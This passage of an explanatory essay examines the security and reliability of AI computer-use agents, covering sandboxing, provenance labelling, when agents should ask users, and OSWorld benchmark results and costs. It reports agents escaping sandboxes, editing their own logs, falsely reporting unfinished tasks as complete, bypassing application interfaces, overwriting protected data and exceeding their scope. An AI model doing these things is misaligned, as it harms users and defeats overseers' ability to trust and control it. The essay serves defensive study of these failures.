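Of the 11 mechanisms that carry over intact, seven are functions and only four are protections. All four protections work at the boundary between the agent and the computer. One is the hook, a piece of the developer's own code that runs before a tool call and can block it. There is much less protection inside the agent. The map shows no counterpart for any of the six mechanisms that measure and limit resource use, for nine of the 12 that concern files, or for five of the six that concern networks.

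Two of the gaps show why copying an old defence is not always enough. An ordinary kernel can keep its log of a program's actions where the program can't change it, but a coding agent can normally write to the file that records its own work, so an investigator can't fully rely on that record. A program that uses too much processor time slows the computer only until someone stops it, whereas stopping an agent that has used too many tokens doesn't recover the money already spent on them.

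Not every missing mechanism is a security hole. The list includes debuggers, which help programmers find faults, and some of the missing limits exist in the underlying operating system. Linux, for example, can restrict the memory of a whole agent even if the agent can't divide that memory among its tasks. For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the verdict comes from the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design, and "missing" means that they found no counterpart, though one may exist. The researchers also tested 25 mechanisms in experiments on the three coding agents. Sixteen verdicts held, seven needed more detail and two changed from missing to degraded.

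The paper goes further and claims that, for security purposes, a coding agent is already an operating system because it meets three criteria. The agent shares the computer's resources among several activities, such as sub-agents and background jobs. It controls a fixed interface, the tool call, through which those activities reach the resources. And it keeps notes, settings or schedules that affect later sessions. A chatbot meets none of these criteria, and an agent that uses tools but remembers nothing meets only the second.

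A web browser also meets all three criteria. It shares the computer among tabs, controls what web pages can reach, and keeps cookies and extensions between sessions. Browsers have much in common with operating systems, and their makers have spent years separating one page from another, so the comparison supports the paper's advice. It also shows how broad the criteria are, since neither a browser nor a coding agent can run without an ordinary kernel to manage the processor and disk. The claim is a good reason to look for missing protections, but "operating system" here describes a position of trust rather than the software that runs a computer.

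### Microsoft Execution Containers

Windows has begun to provide some of the protection at the boundary. In June 2026 Microsoft announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), which became generally available on Windows 11 in October, as eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Execution Containers GA* (2026) confirms. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) gives the date as 7 October and says the first stable version works with Rust, .NET and Node.js.

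A developer using MXC declares a policy covering the files, network connections, processes and parts of the user interface that a piece of software may use. Windows enforces the policy while the software runs. For example, the policy for a coding agent repairing a small program might allow it to change the project folder and connect to one site that supplies software libraries. If the model writes a script that tries to open the user's tax folder, Windows blocks the attempt, whether the script came from a mistake, a prompt injection or a misunderstood request.

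Microsoft's June 2026 announcement, *Windows platform security for AI agents*, describes two forms of isolation. Process isolation puts a boundary around a single running program. It starts quickly, so it suits coding agents, which may run hundreds of short scripts in an afternoon. GitHub had already adopted it for Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, to restrict the code the model generates and runs.

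Session isolation separates the agent from the user's whole working environment, including the desktop, clipboard, mouse and keyboard. The session runs under a different user account, so the agent starts with that account's rights instead of Anna's. This goes further than the second desktop in UFO2, which had its own mouse and keyboard but kept the user's identity. The separate account also lets Windows record the agent's actions apart from Anna's. However, the first version supported only sessions without an interactive desktop, so it couldn't contain an agent that works by clicking on windows.

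MXC does well on the three tests because Windows applies the limits outside the model. How much it protects depends on the policy, and a developer who grants access to the whole user folder has contained very little. Microsoft planned to let companies use Intune, its service for managing computers, to set such limits centrally and require isolation for particular agents. Millward reported in October that the Intune policies for process containers were still due "soon". Until an administrator can impose a policy, each agent's developer largely determines the limits.

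Three other additions were on the June roadmap. One would run agents in Linux containers so that they could use tools written for Linux. Another would apply the same policies to agents on rented PCs in Microsoft's data centres. The third, the micro-VM, is a small virtual machine for riskier work, such as running code from an unknown source. An agent in an ordinary container shares the Windows kernel with everything else on the computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a separate layer called a hypervisor uses features of the processor to isolate it from the rest of the computer. Microsoft says it wants this stronger boundary because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

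A policy can also break up dangerous combinations of permissions. Simon Willison calls one such combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three could follow a stranger's instructions to send private data out. If the policy blocks network connections while the agent handles Anna's tax files, a prompt injection may spoil the work but can't make the agent send the files anywhere. But useful tasks often need all three. An agent that answers Anna's email has to read strangers' messages, look things up in her documents and send replies.

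### AgentKernel and the origin of data

AgentKernel, which Zou and colleagues at Tsinghua University proposed in September 2026, addresses this difficulty by tracking where data came from. Like AIOS, it is a layer between agents and the ordinary kernel, but its main purpose is security. An agent can reach the model, its tools and its stored memory only through three interfaces that AgentKernel controls.

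In AgentKernel, each agent gets a signed digital identity card recording its developer, the code it runs, its operator and where it is deployed. AgentKernel keeps the private key, so the agent can't copy the key and can sign things only through AgentKernel. MXC's accounts also give agents an identity, but mainly to control and record what happens on a Windows computer. AgentKernel's cards are also meant to let agents from different organisations check one another.

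The developer, the operator and the current situation each set a limit on the agent's permissions, and AgentKernel allows only what all three allow. In the notation of Zou and colleagues,

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

An agent has only the permissions that the developer's policy, the operator's policy and the policy for the current situation all grant. If the developer permits reading, writing and network access, the operator permits reading and writing, and the situation calls for reading only, the agent can only read. A single permissive policy therefore can't widen an agent's authority, but the rule doesn't help if all three are too permissive. Sub-agents can never receive more authority than their parent has.

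AgentKernel also labels everything that enters the context window by origin, from fully trusted system text down to untrusted content. The labels stay with the information when the agent saves it. Without them, the agent could save a note from a web page today and read it next month with no sign that it came from a stranger.

Labelling gets harder when the agent combines sources. In an example from Zou and colleagues, one session contains a user's preference, which is trusted and public, a private email, which is trusted and secret, and an excerpt from a web page, which is untrusted and public. A cautious system would label everything saved from that session untrusted and secret, the worst label on both scales, and the agent could then hardly use even the user's preference. AgentKernel instead works out which sources support each saved item and labels it accordingly, so the preference stays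 trusted and public.

The finer labels are more useful but less safe, because AgentKernel may give an item a better label than it should if a writer blurs the line between one source and another. Zou and colleagues accept this risk, partly because another check follows. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel gives the Linux kernel a list of the files and network addresses the tool may use, written as small eBPF programs, which SchedCP also used. The limits also apply to any programs the tool starts. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares the record of what ran with the agent's plan, which can reveal steps that the model reported as complete but never carried out.

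AgentKernel is so far a design, and Zou and colleagues have yet to report how much its checks slow an agent down or how many attacks they stop. eBPF works mainly on Linux, so other systems would need an equivalent. Two of the checks also use language models, one to look for manipulative text and the other to assess whether an action fits the user's goal. Users have to trust these models, although nobody can verify them in the way Anderson required. MXC is designed to do less, but developers can already use it.

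### Actions that are allowed but wrong

A container limits how much damage an agent can do. If Anna has 100,000 files and the agent can reach only 400 of them, a mistaken command can't harm the other 99,600 as long as the container works. But the agent can still delete the wrong file among the 400. If Anna asks it to remove an old draft and it removes the final version from the same folder, the container won't prevent the mistake, because deleting either file requires the same permission.

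AgentKernel has the same limit by design. Zou and colleagues classify a poor decision that complies with the policy as a reliability problem, which their security guarantees don't cover. This is a sensible boundary for a security system, but it doesn't prevent the loss of Anna's document.

Narrower permissions help up to a point. A system could give the agent access only to the old draft, and only for this task, so that it couldn't touch the final version. But someone has to identify the old draft in advance. If Anna does it, the agent has saved her very little work. If a model does it, the mistake may just happen earlier, when the model sets the permissions. Some tasks also need broad access. An agent can't remove duplicate photos from a collection unless it can delete any photo in it.

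A second model could check whether each action matches the request, as AgentKernel's does in doubtful cases. This would probably catch some mistakes, such as sending an invoice to the wrong department. But the second model may misinterpret the request in the same way as the first. It also has only the information the software gives it, and can't account for something Anna never mentioned, such as which of two similar drafts she still needs.

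### When an agent should ask

The obvious way to limit an agent's authority is to have it ask the user before it acts. AIOS requires the user's confirmation before an agent deletes a file, and the Doubao assistant leaves payments to the user. Both follow fixed rules about types of action, which work badly when the need to ask depends on the situation. For example, an agent sending a file to "Anna" needs to ask which Anna only if the address book lists more than one.

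In *VeriOS*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents to recognise when to ask the user a question. Some earlier agents estimated their own confidence at each step and handed control to the user when it was low, without explaining the problem. A VeriOS agent instead asks a question and carries out the step itself after the user answers.

Wu, Qu and colleagues collected 622 screenshots from phones, tablets, computers and websites. About four in ten showed normal situations. In the rest, something had gone wrong on the screen (such as an unexpected pop-up), the next action was sensitive (such as sharing the user's location), the request left out necessary information, or there were several reasonable choices. People wrote the question an agent should ask in each of these cases, and the user's answer.

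Existing agents were poor at telling the five kinds of situation apart, with accuracies from 46.52% to 60.96%. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 187 screenshots, 82 of them normal, so an agent that always answered "normal" would have scored about 44%. The best VeriOS agent reached 80.21%. Some of its mistakes may have been harmless, since an agent that confuses missing information with a choice between options would still ask the user a question.

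Wu, Qu and colleagues split each training example in two. One half taught the model to recognise the situation and ask the right question. The other gave it the question and the answer, and taught it to choose the right action. The smaller of their two models got 57.22% of the steps right when the two halves were kept together in the training order, but only 30.48% when it learned all of one skill before starting on the other.

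The table compares the larger VeriOS agent, after this first stage of training, with the best of the 13 existing agents. It shows numbers of screenshots, converted from the published percentages.

| Situation | Screenshots | Correct actions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Correct actions, VeriOS agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasonable choices | 42 | 7 | 19 |
| Missing information | 14 | 3 | 10 |
| Something wrong on the screen | 22 | 11 | 18 |
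| Sensitive action | 27 | 21 | 25 |
| Normal | 82 | 59 | 57 |
| All | 187 | 101 (54.01%) | 129 (68.98%) |

The VeriOS agent did much better than the Qwen agent in situations that called for a question and about as well in normal ones. But the Qwen agent appears to have worked without the users' answers. No agent can be expected to fill in an address it has never been given, so part of the gain comes from having the answer rather than from recognising when to ask. Even with an answer, the VeriOS agent chose the right action in fewer than half of the cases with several reasonable choices.

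Wu, Qu and colleagues report that further training raised the overall score to 73.83%. They give the average improvement over the strongest existing agent as 19.72%, and as 20.64% in the situations that call for a question. The scores for the five situations would average only about 70% on this mix of screenshots, so the lower figure in the table is safer to rely on. These results are all for single steps, whereas a wrong click in the middle of a real task would change every screen after it.

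The study doesn't measure the effects of asking too often, which could decide whether people keep using such an agent. The agent should ask a question in more than half of the study's screenshots, but the proportion is probably far lower in everyday use. Suppose an agent asks in 80% of the situations where it should and in 10% of those where it shouldn't. If about 60 of 100 steps needed a question, as in the study, it would ask 48 useful questions and 4 needless ones. If only 5 did, it would ask 4 useful questions and about 10 needless ones.

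Fourteen interruptions at 15 seconds each would take Anna three and a half minutes, perhaps longer than doing the task herself. The bigger danger is that she gets used to answering "yes". Windows Vista asked for approval so often that many users complained, and Microsoft reduced the number of requests in Windows 7. After ten needless questions, Anna may approve the eleventh without noticing that it concerns the final draft.

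Containment can reduce how often an agent has to ask the user for permission. If the agent works on a copy of a folder, in a container without network access, it can edit and delete files there without asking, and the user only has to approve replacing the originals. The agent also doesn't need permission for actions that the computer can reliably undo. It still needs permission to make payments, send messages to other people or delete anything permanently.

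The wording of the approval question also matters. Anna learns very little from a request to "finish sending the report". Ordinary code can take the recipient's full address and the file name directly from the tool call, so that she sees what will happen rather than the model's description of it. Her approval should cover only that message. If the agent treats it as permission to send email in general, it may send the next message to the other Anna without asking.

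## How reliably agents finish long tasks

Researchers usually use the OSWorld benchmark to measure how reliably agents finish their work. LiteCUA completed about one in seven of its tasks in May 2025, and agents now score higher on it than people did. In June 2026, OSWorld's developers released a harder version with tasks that typically take a person an hour or two. Most attempts at those tasks still end with something missing or wrong.

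### How OSWorld tests an agent

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks in a Linux virtual machine with real applications such as a spreadsheet program, an image editor and a web browser. A configuration file puts the machine into the same starting state for every attempt at a task. The agent then receives an instruction and works until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. Afterward, a script checks files or settings from the machine. It checks only the final state, so an agent that edits a file from the command line gets the same credit as one that uses the menus.

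In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot into a document at the cursor. Before the agent starts, the setup opens the document in LibreOffice and presses the down arrow eight times, which puts the cursor on the ninth line. If LibreOffice is still loading when the key presses arrive, the cursor ends up in the wrong place, and an agent that follows the instruction may still fail.

On OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark, the best agent tested completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed 72.36%. The agents had most trouble with visual grounding (finding the right element on the screen) and with knowing how the applications worked.

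Errors in the benchmark caused some of the failures. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), the developers spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release, but users still reported more than 300 faults, which a team of about ten people took two months to fix. Some websites had started to block automated visitors, and one had removed the download button that a task depended on. Other tasks had more than one right answer. An instruction to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, for example, did not specify how to treat the empty line between them, and the checking script accepted only one choice.

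The best agent on the repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, scored 60.76% in July 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results, in which an agent first passed the human score in December 2025, with ten attempts at each task. Another passed it in February 2026 with one attempt at each. By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% using only the graphical interface, and an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed that can also run code had reached 90.2%. The size of the agents' lead is uncertain because the human score comes from the original tasks, whose faults may have cost people points too.

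Most of these tasks need fewer than ten clicks, key presses or text entries and would take a person a few minutes, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. The median task needs six such actions, which is enough to fill the background of a picture already open in an image editor.

### From minutes to hours

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) replaced the older benchmark's tasks with 108 that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, about 48 times as long. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the older benchmark.

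In one task, the agent must submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an email account, compares them with charges on a bank website, and works out which of several amounts on a receipt is correct. The form requires an employee number that appears only in an earlier claim. While the agent works, a new email arrives and changes the details. Two pieces of evidence conflict, so the agent should also ask the user about them before submitting. A language model plays the user and answers only from facts the developers gave it.

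The developers host the 31 websites themselves so that changes on the live internet can't break the tasks again. Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, such as a correct amount or an attached document. Epoch AI defines full completion as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score as the average fraction of checkpoints that pass, with more weight on important ones. FRIDAY relied on a model to judge its work, but here ordinary code determines nearly 90% of the score, and a model judges the rest, such as whether an email suits the occasion.

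The table shows results from the paper, with a limit of 500 steps. "Batched" means that the model could request several actions at once.

| Model | Completed in full | Partial score | Tool calls per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 482 | $72.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 597 | $33.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $35.80 |
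| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 150 | $25.50 |
| MiniMax M3, one action at a time | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2.40 |

Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but it completed about 22 of the 108 new tasks. On the rest, it passed an average of 43% of the checkpoints by weight. For most purposes, a partly correct expense claim is no better than none, because someone has to check which details are right.

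Extra computation mostly raised the partial score or had no effect. GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks within 150 steps as within 500. It also matched Opus 4.7's partial score with a quarter of the output tokens, though Opus completed more tasks.

Longer tasks were harder to finish. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models compared completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, or any task that takes longer.

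However, the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how difficult it is for agents. Among tasks that a skilled person could do in under half an hour, 11.1% were easy for agents and 44.4% were hard. Agents that work from occasional screenshots often can't close a moving pop-up or check that a video looks right, which people can do with hardly any effort.

### Scores since June

Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) noted in September that the official leaderboard had not changed since 25 June. Newer figures come from the companies or from Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark. Steel.dev, an unofficial tracker, lists most of these figures with the conditions of each run.

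| System | Who ran the test | Completed in full | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | Modified tasks and grading |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% | August version |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | $15.70 per task |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not listed | 72.6% | Offline subset of the August version |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | not listed | 69.2% | Same subset, best of three runs |

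Full completion appears to have doubled in about two months, from Opus 4.8's 20.6% to Fable 5.1's 41.7%, but the test conditions also changed. Such changes can affect scores considerably. Claude Opus 5 completed 31.43% of tasks in a Snorkel AI run listed by Steel.dev, 44.33% on the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, and 39.6% in Anthropic's own table, which Tabbit reproduces. The 12.9-point difference between the lowest and highest of these scores is larger than the gap between most rival models.

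Comparisons within one table are safer than comparisons across tables. In Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scores 2.1 percentage points higher than Opus 5, a difference of about two tasks. Fable's safety filters stopped it on some tasks, which then scored zero, so some of its failures were not due to a lack of ability.

Steel.dev's list from late November doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better computer use with fewer output tokens, so the next scores will probably be higher. Even at 41.7%, a user who hands over an afternoon's work can expect to find something wrong with the result more often than not.

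### How small errors add up

One explanation for the drop between the two benchmarks is that longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. If every step has to succeed, each succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of finishing a task of n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 6 steps | 30 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94% | 74% | 4% |
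| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 73% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 97% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would look competent on OSWorld but fail almost every task on OSWorld 2.0. Cutting its error rate from one step in 100 to one in 1,000 would make little difference on a six-step task, but would raise its chance of completing a 318-step task from 4% to 73%.

Real agents don't follow this formula closely. If Opus 4.8 took about 30 steps per task on the older benchmark, its 83.5% score there implies a success rate of 99.4% per step. On OSWorld 2.0, it made 190 calls per task when acting one step at a time. The formula predicts that it would complete 32% of those tasks, but it completed 18.5%. With batched actions, it made 482 calls per task and completed slightly more, 20.6%, though the formula predicts only 6%.

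More model calls can help because agents use some of them to notice and repair mistakes. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong but fixes nine in ten of those errors does as well as one that gets 0.1% wrong. Over 318 steps, those repairs raise its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error from 4% to 73%. A wrong click on a menu is easy to repair, since the agent can see the wrong menu and close it.

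Errors may also cluster, because an agent that misreads a rule at the start can go on to fill in a dozen fields wrongly. Clustering would leave more tasks free of errors. An agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong makes an average of 3.18 errors in a 318-step task. If these were scattered at random, 4% of tasks would have no errors, compared with half of the tasks if all the errors fell in the other half.

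The partial scores suggest that passed checkpoints cluster heavily in the same tasks. If each of 27 checkpoints had an independent 54.8% chance of passing, all 27 would pass about once in 11 million attempts, but Opus 4.8 passed every checkpoint on one task in five.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* analysis also suggests that failures don't strike tasks at random. It applies a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty, to 1,835 results. In pairs of one success and one failure kept out of the fitting, the model assigned the higher chance of success to the attempt that succeeded 93.7% of the time. Differences between strong and weak agents account for part of this accuracy, but it would be hard to predict results so well if failures were random across tasks.

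### Where the agents go wrong

XLANG Lab and its collaborators read the records of the runs to see what went wrong. The agents could generally click buttons and write code, but they had more difficulty keeping track of a whole task, especially when they had to infer something the instructions didn't state.

In one task, an agent must process purchase orders according to rules that arrive in a team chat. While the agent is working on one request, a new message replaces one of the rules, and the budget changes later. Agents tended to stick to their existing plans. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus 4.7 left the workbook's structure intact but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase.

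The two models differed in the same way on other tasks. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and calls to software interfaces, which is fast but goes wrong when a requirement is visible only in the application. Opus 4.7 divided its effort about evenly between code and the screen. It acted more like a person, but sometimes worked for hundreds of steps without getting closer to a correct result.

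Agents also forget details during long tasks. An amount that an agent reads near the beginning may be missing or wrong when it fills in a form 300 steps later, because the only record of it is in the agent's condensed reasoning. In Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, one of the benchmark's developers, gives this as a reason why agents sometimes pass a difficult checkpoint and fail an easy one. Writing such details to a file as soon as they appear would be a simple precaution.

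Agents also fail when the page changes while they are thinking. On a hotel booking site in the benchmark, an advertisement drifts across the page. The agent takes a screenshot and finds the close button, but the button moves before the agent clicks. Yuan compares the agent to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act. A more intelligent model won't solve this problem if it takes longer to think.

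Other mistakes came from a lack of specialist knowledge. Given an engineering drawing of a bracket, agents built a 3D model that looked right but had the wrong dimensions. In a video task, they produced a file that resembled the requested edit but lacked the timeline an editor would need to change it later.

### The same task every time

Because a success rate is an average over tasks, two agents with the same rate may be very different to work with. Suppose one agent completes the same 90% of tasks every time and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. The first agent's user soon learns which tasks to do by hand. A user of the second can't rely on it for any task, since the chance of it getting the same monthly report right ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

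Published scores seldom show whether an agent can complete the same task every time. Most entries on the OSWorld-Verified board, including Fable 5's 86.0%, come from a single run. On OSWorld 2.0, Google reported the best of three runs, and Anthropic reported an average of five runs for Opus 5. Neither figure shows the share of tasks that succeeded in every run.

Agent S3, a framework from the company Simular, completed an average of 62.6% of OSWorld-Verified tasks over ten runs with GPT-5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. If every task had the same 62.6% chance of success, the standard deviation would have been about 2.5 points, so some tasks must have succeeded or failed more consistently.

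The spread also allows a rough estimate of how often a task's result changed between runs. A task that succeeds with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number of tasks completed. With about 360 tasks and a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, p(1 − p) must average about 0.08. Two runs of the same task disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so about 16% of tasks would have different results in two runs. Both runs would succeed on about 54% of tasks, while a single run succeeds on 62.6% on average. Ten runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, so the true figures could be quite different.

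Simular also made use of this variation. When Agent S3 attempted each task ten times and the system selected the most promising attempt, its score rose to 69.9%. The improvement can only have come from tasks that the agent completed in some attempts but not all.

This method works in a benchmark because each of the ten attempts can start on a fresh copy of the virtual machine, and the system can discard the nine it doesn't choose. If Anna's agent tried ten times to answer a customer from her real computer, the customer might receive ten emails. Repeated attempts are therefore practical for work that stays inside a copy, such as editing a document or repairing a program, but much less practical for work that reaches other people.

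### Knowing whether a step worked

An agent has to detect its errors before it can repair them. According to Yuan, agents often submit unfinished tasks as complete, and they tend not to recheck earlier steps even when something looks wrong partway through.

The records of the runs suggest that agents have less trouble checking their work than acting on what they find. The agents spent about as much of their effort on checking (9.8%) as on carrying out actions (10.1%), but every model spent less than 7% on recovery and repair combined. In the expense task, one agent read the rules for account codes and compared the bank charges with the receipts. It then treated submitting the claim as proof of success, although the claim could still contain wrong fields or lack documents.

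A confirmation message shows only that a website received a form, not that the amount is right. A better check would be to reopen the claim and compare each field with the receipts and the original request. This takes more steps, and an agent that misread a receipt may well misread it the same way again.

Sometimes the evidence conflicts. In another task, the agent has to buy two concert tickets for adjacent seats. Two seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but their numbers in the page's code aren't consecutive. Looking at the screen again wouldn't reveal the conflict.

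The history of OSWorld shows how hard it is to write a reliable check. People who knew the tasks well spent hundreds of hours writing scripts to check small jobs with a known result, and the scripts still rejected correct answers. An agent has a harder job, because it has to come up with its checks while it works, for tasks nobody has prepared.

False alarms also matter, because an agent may repeat a step that had already worked. Suppose a checker catches 90% of wrong steps but also rejects 5% of correct ones. In a task of 318 steps with three errors, it would probably catch two or three of the errors and reject about 16 correct steps. Repeating a step such as "set the title to Sales 2025" does no harm, but repeating a payment that only seemed to have failed could cost the user a good deal of money.

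OpenAI's *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026) lists checking finished work against its original requirements as one of the company's research goals. OpenAI is working with Ironclad, which makes contract-management software, to turn contract work into training tasks. Contracts are a sensible place to start because a company's rules about them are often explicit enough to check the work against.

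### Taking back a wrong action

An agent that notices an error may need to undo what it did, which is often possible for files on the computer. AIOS can restore an earlier version of a document, and a virtual machine can return to a snapshot that includes its programs and settings.

Several mistakes by agents in OSWorld 2.0 show the limits of undoing an agent's actions. One agent saw that the disk had about 398 megabytes free and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. Deleting the audio would repair most of the damage. Another agent responded to an unexpected prompt by repeatedly force-quitting LibreOffice, ignoring its warnings about recovering documents. A snapshot could restore the saved files, but anything held only in LibreOffice's memory might be lost.

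A third agent uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for sharing code, along with a file that contained a secret API key. Anyone who could open the project may have copied the key, so deleting the file doesn't make it secret again. The owner has to cancel the key and issue a new one. Similarly, a user can apologise for a sent message or correct it, but can't make the recipient forget it.

Rolling back the computer can make such a mistake worse. Suppose an agent emails a report, discovers an error in its spreadsheet and restores a snapshot from before the email. The message is still in the recipient's inbox, but the rollback may have erased the agent's record of sending it. If so, the agent will send a second report when it repeats the task. The agent therefore needs a log that the rollback doesn't change, and has to check it before repeating any action that affects something outside the computer.

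Agents also lose some protection when they work around an application. The developers checked 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 for this behavior. Agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden information from applications in about 14%. An agent that uses a spreadsheet's menus can usually undo a change, but when GPT-5.5 overwrote the protected row by editing the workbook's file, the change would not have appeared in the software's undo history.

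Some of this behaviour may already be less common. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent can still make mistakes within its scope, such as sending the wrong version of a report to the right person.

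The best defence is to put the irreversible step last. An agent can draft an expense claim, email or payment in hundreds of reversible steps, then check the whole draft before submitting or sending it. Email programs with an "undo" option apply the same principle by holding each message for a few seconds before sending it. The approach fails when an irreversible step has to come early, such as when an agent must ask a supplier for a price before it can do anything else.

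### What a finished task costs

The cost per attempt in the OSWorld 2.0 results understates what a user pays for each completed task. Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per attempt and completed 20.6% of tasks, so each completed task cost about $350. For GPT-5.5, the figure was about $196. For MiniMax M3, it was only about $52, but the model completed just five of the 108 tasks, and a user would have had to identify which tasks those were.

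A person who earns $40 an hour would do a typical task for $64. Simular's agent cost $15.70 per attempt and completed 28.25% of tasks. If a person spends 15 minutes checking each result, which costs $10, and redoes the task from scratch whenever the agent has failed, the average cost is 15.70 + 10 + 0.7175 × 64, or about $72. That is more than the $64 the task would cost without the agent. At these prices, the agent would have to complete just over 40% of tasks to save money.

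This may be too pessimistic, because a person could often finish the agent's work instead of starting again. But finding one wrong amount in an expense claim that looks finished can take longer than copying the amounts from the receipts. In either case, an agent that checked its work better would save money even if it completed no more tasks, because a person wouldn't have to inspect everything it did.

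Agents are getting faster. In OpenAI's simulations on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75, while a person takes a median of about 96 minutes per task across the full set. The user can also do something else while the agent works, as long as it doesn't need the same screen or keep asking questions.

Agents spend some of their time on unnecessary steps. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) compares agents with the shortest routes people found through the original OSWorld tasks. It reports that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as needed. The best agent completed 42.5% of the tasks but scored only 17.4% on the strictest measure of efficiency.

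The strongest models can also be slow because they generate so much text before they act. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) cites measurements by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on a general set of tests and took over four minutes to produce its first token. These were not computer-use tasks, and Anthropic offers a faster mode at twice the price. An agent that waited four minutes between a screenshot and a click could fill in an expense form overnight, but it would be too slow to catch the moving advertisement on the hotel site.
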